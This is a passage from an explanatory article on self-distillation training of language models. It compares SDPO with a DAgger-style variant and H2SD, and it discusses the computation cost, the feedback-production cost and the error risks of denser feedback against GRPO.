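The teacher is better on average than the student but rarely gives the mediocre answer. The step on reverse KL, the measure used in SDPO's basic form, mainly takes probability away from that answer. Most of that probability goes to the bad answer, which the student already gave more often than the excellent one. The step on cross-entropy moves every probability a tenth of the way to the teacher's value, so the average reward also moves a tenth of the way to the teacher's. The guarantee applies to these idealised steps, but an ordinary gradient step on the three output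 sums would lower the average reward in this example with either loss.

The name DAgger comes from a 2011 imitation-learning algorithm in which an expert supplies the right action for situations the learner gets into. Agrawal and colleagues use a whole distribution over actions instead of a single action. Their version corrects a second weakness of SDPO, which compares student and teacher at each token separately. An early choice that looks harmless can lead to a position where student and teacher disagree strongly, so the new method passes part of the later disagreement back to the earlier choice. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it generally did better than SDPO on four science subjects and was more stable in long runs. It can also learn from samples alone, so the teacher can be a person or a model whose probabilities are hidden.

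### What denser feedback costs

The extra computation is usually modest. Scoring an existing attempt a second time is much faster than writing it. In the experiments by Shan and colleagues, the second scoring added 13% to total training time for programming and 2% for mathematics. Training the teacher as well added 30% to 55%.

Producing the feedback can take more work. Error messages take almost no extra work once someone has written the tests, but essays and medical advice have no such tests. The critic in Kara and Ersoy's experiment was about 19 times the size of the student. In *H2SD*, Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026) likewise had a stronger model write a hint for every training problem. Their method lets the reward set the direction of the update after a success, but after a failure it pulls the student directly towards the self-teacher with the hint, because changing only the size of an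 update doesn't provide a better alternative. On Sudoku puzzles, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 62.5%, compared with 21.5% for GRPO and 26.0% for ordinary self-distillation with the same hints. In mathematics, where GRPO already worked well, the method averaged 69.9%, compared with 69.2% for GRPO.

Denser feedback can also introduce more errors into training. A wrong verdict supplies one wrong number for a whole attempt, whereas a misleading comment can supply a different wrong correction for each of thousands of tokens. When Li, Nijkamp and colleagues applied SDPO to a model with no earlier fine-tuning, its performance fell almost to zero, probably because the model couldn't yet interpret feedback in its prompt. Training the teacher too only delayed the collapse. Performance also collapsed on difficult mathematics, where one imprecise correction can spoil an otherwise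 sound derivation.

A trainer can mix the two signals. Hübotter and colleagues tried weighting the advantage 90% GRPO and 10% SDPO. The mix clearly improved on SDPO alone for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which interpreted the feedback unreliably, but was slightly worse than SDPO alone for larger models.
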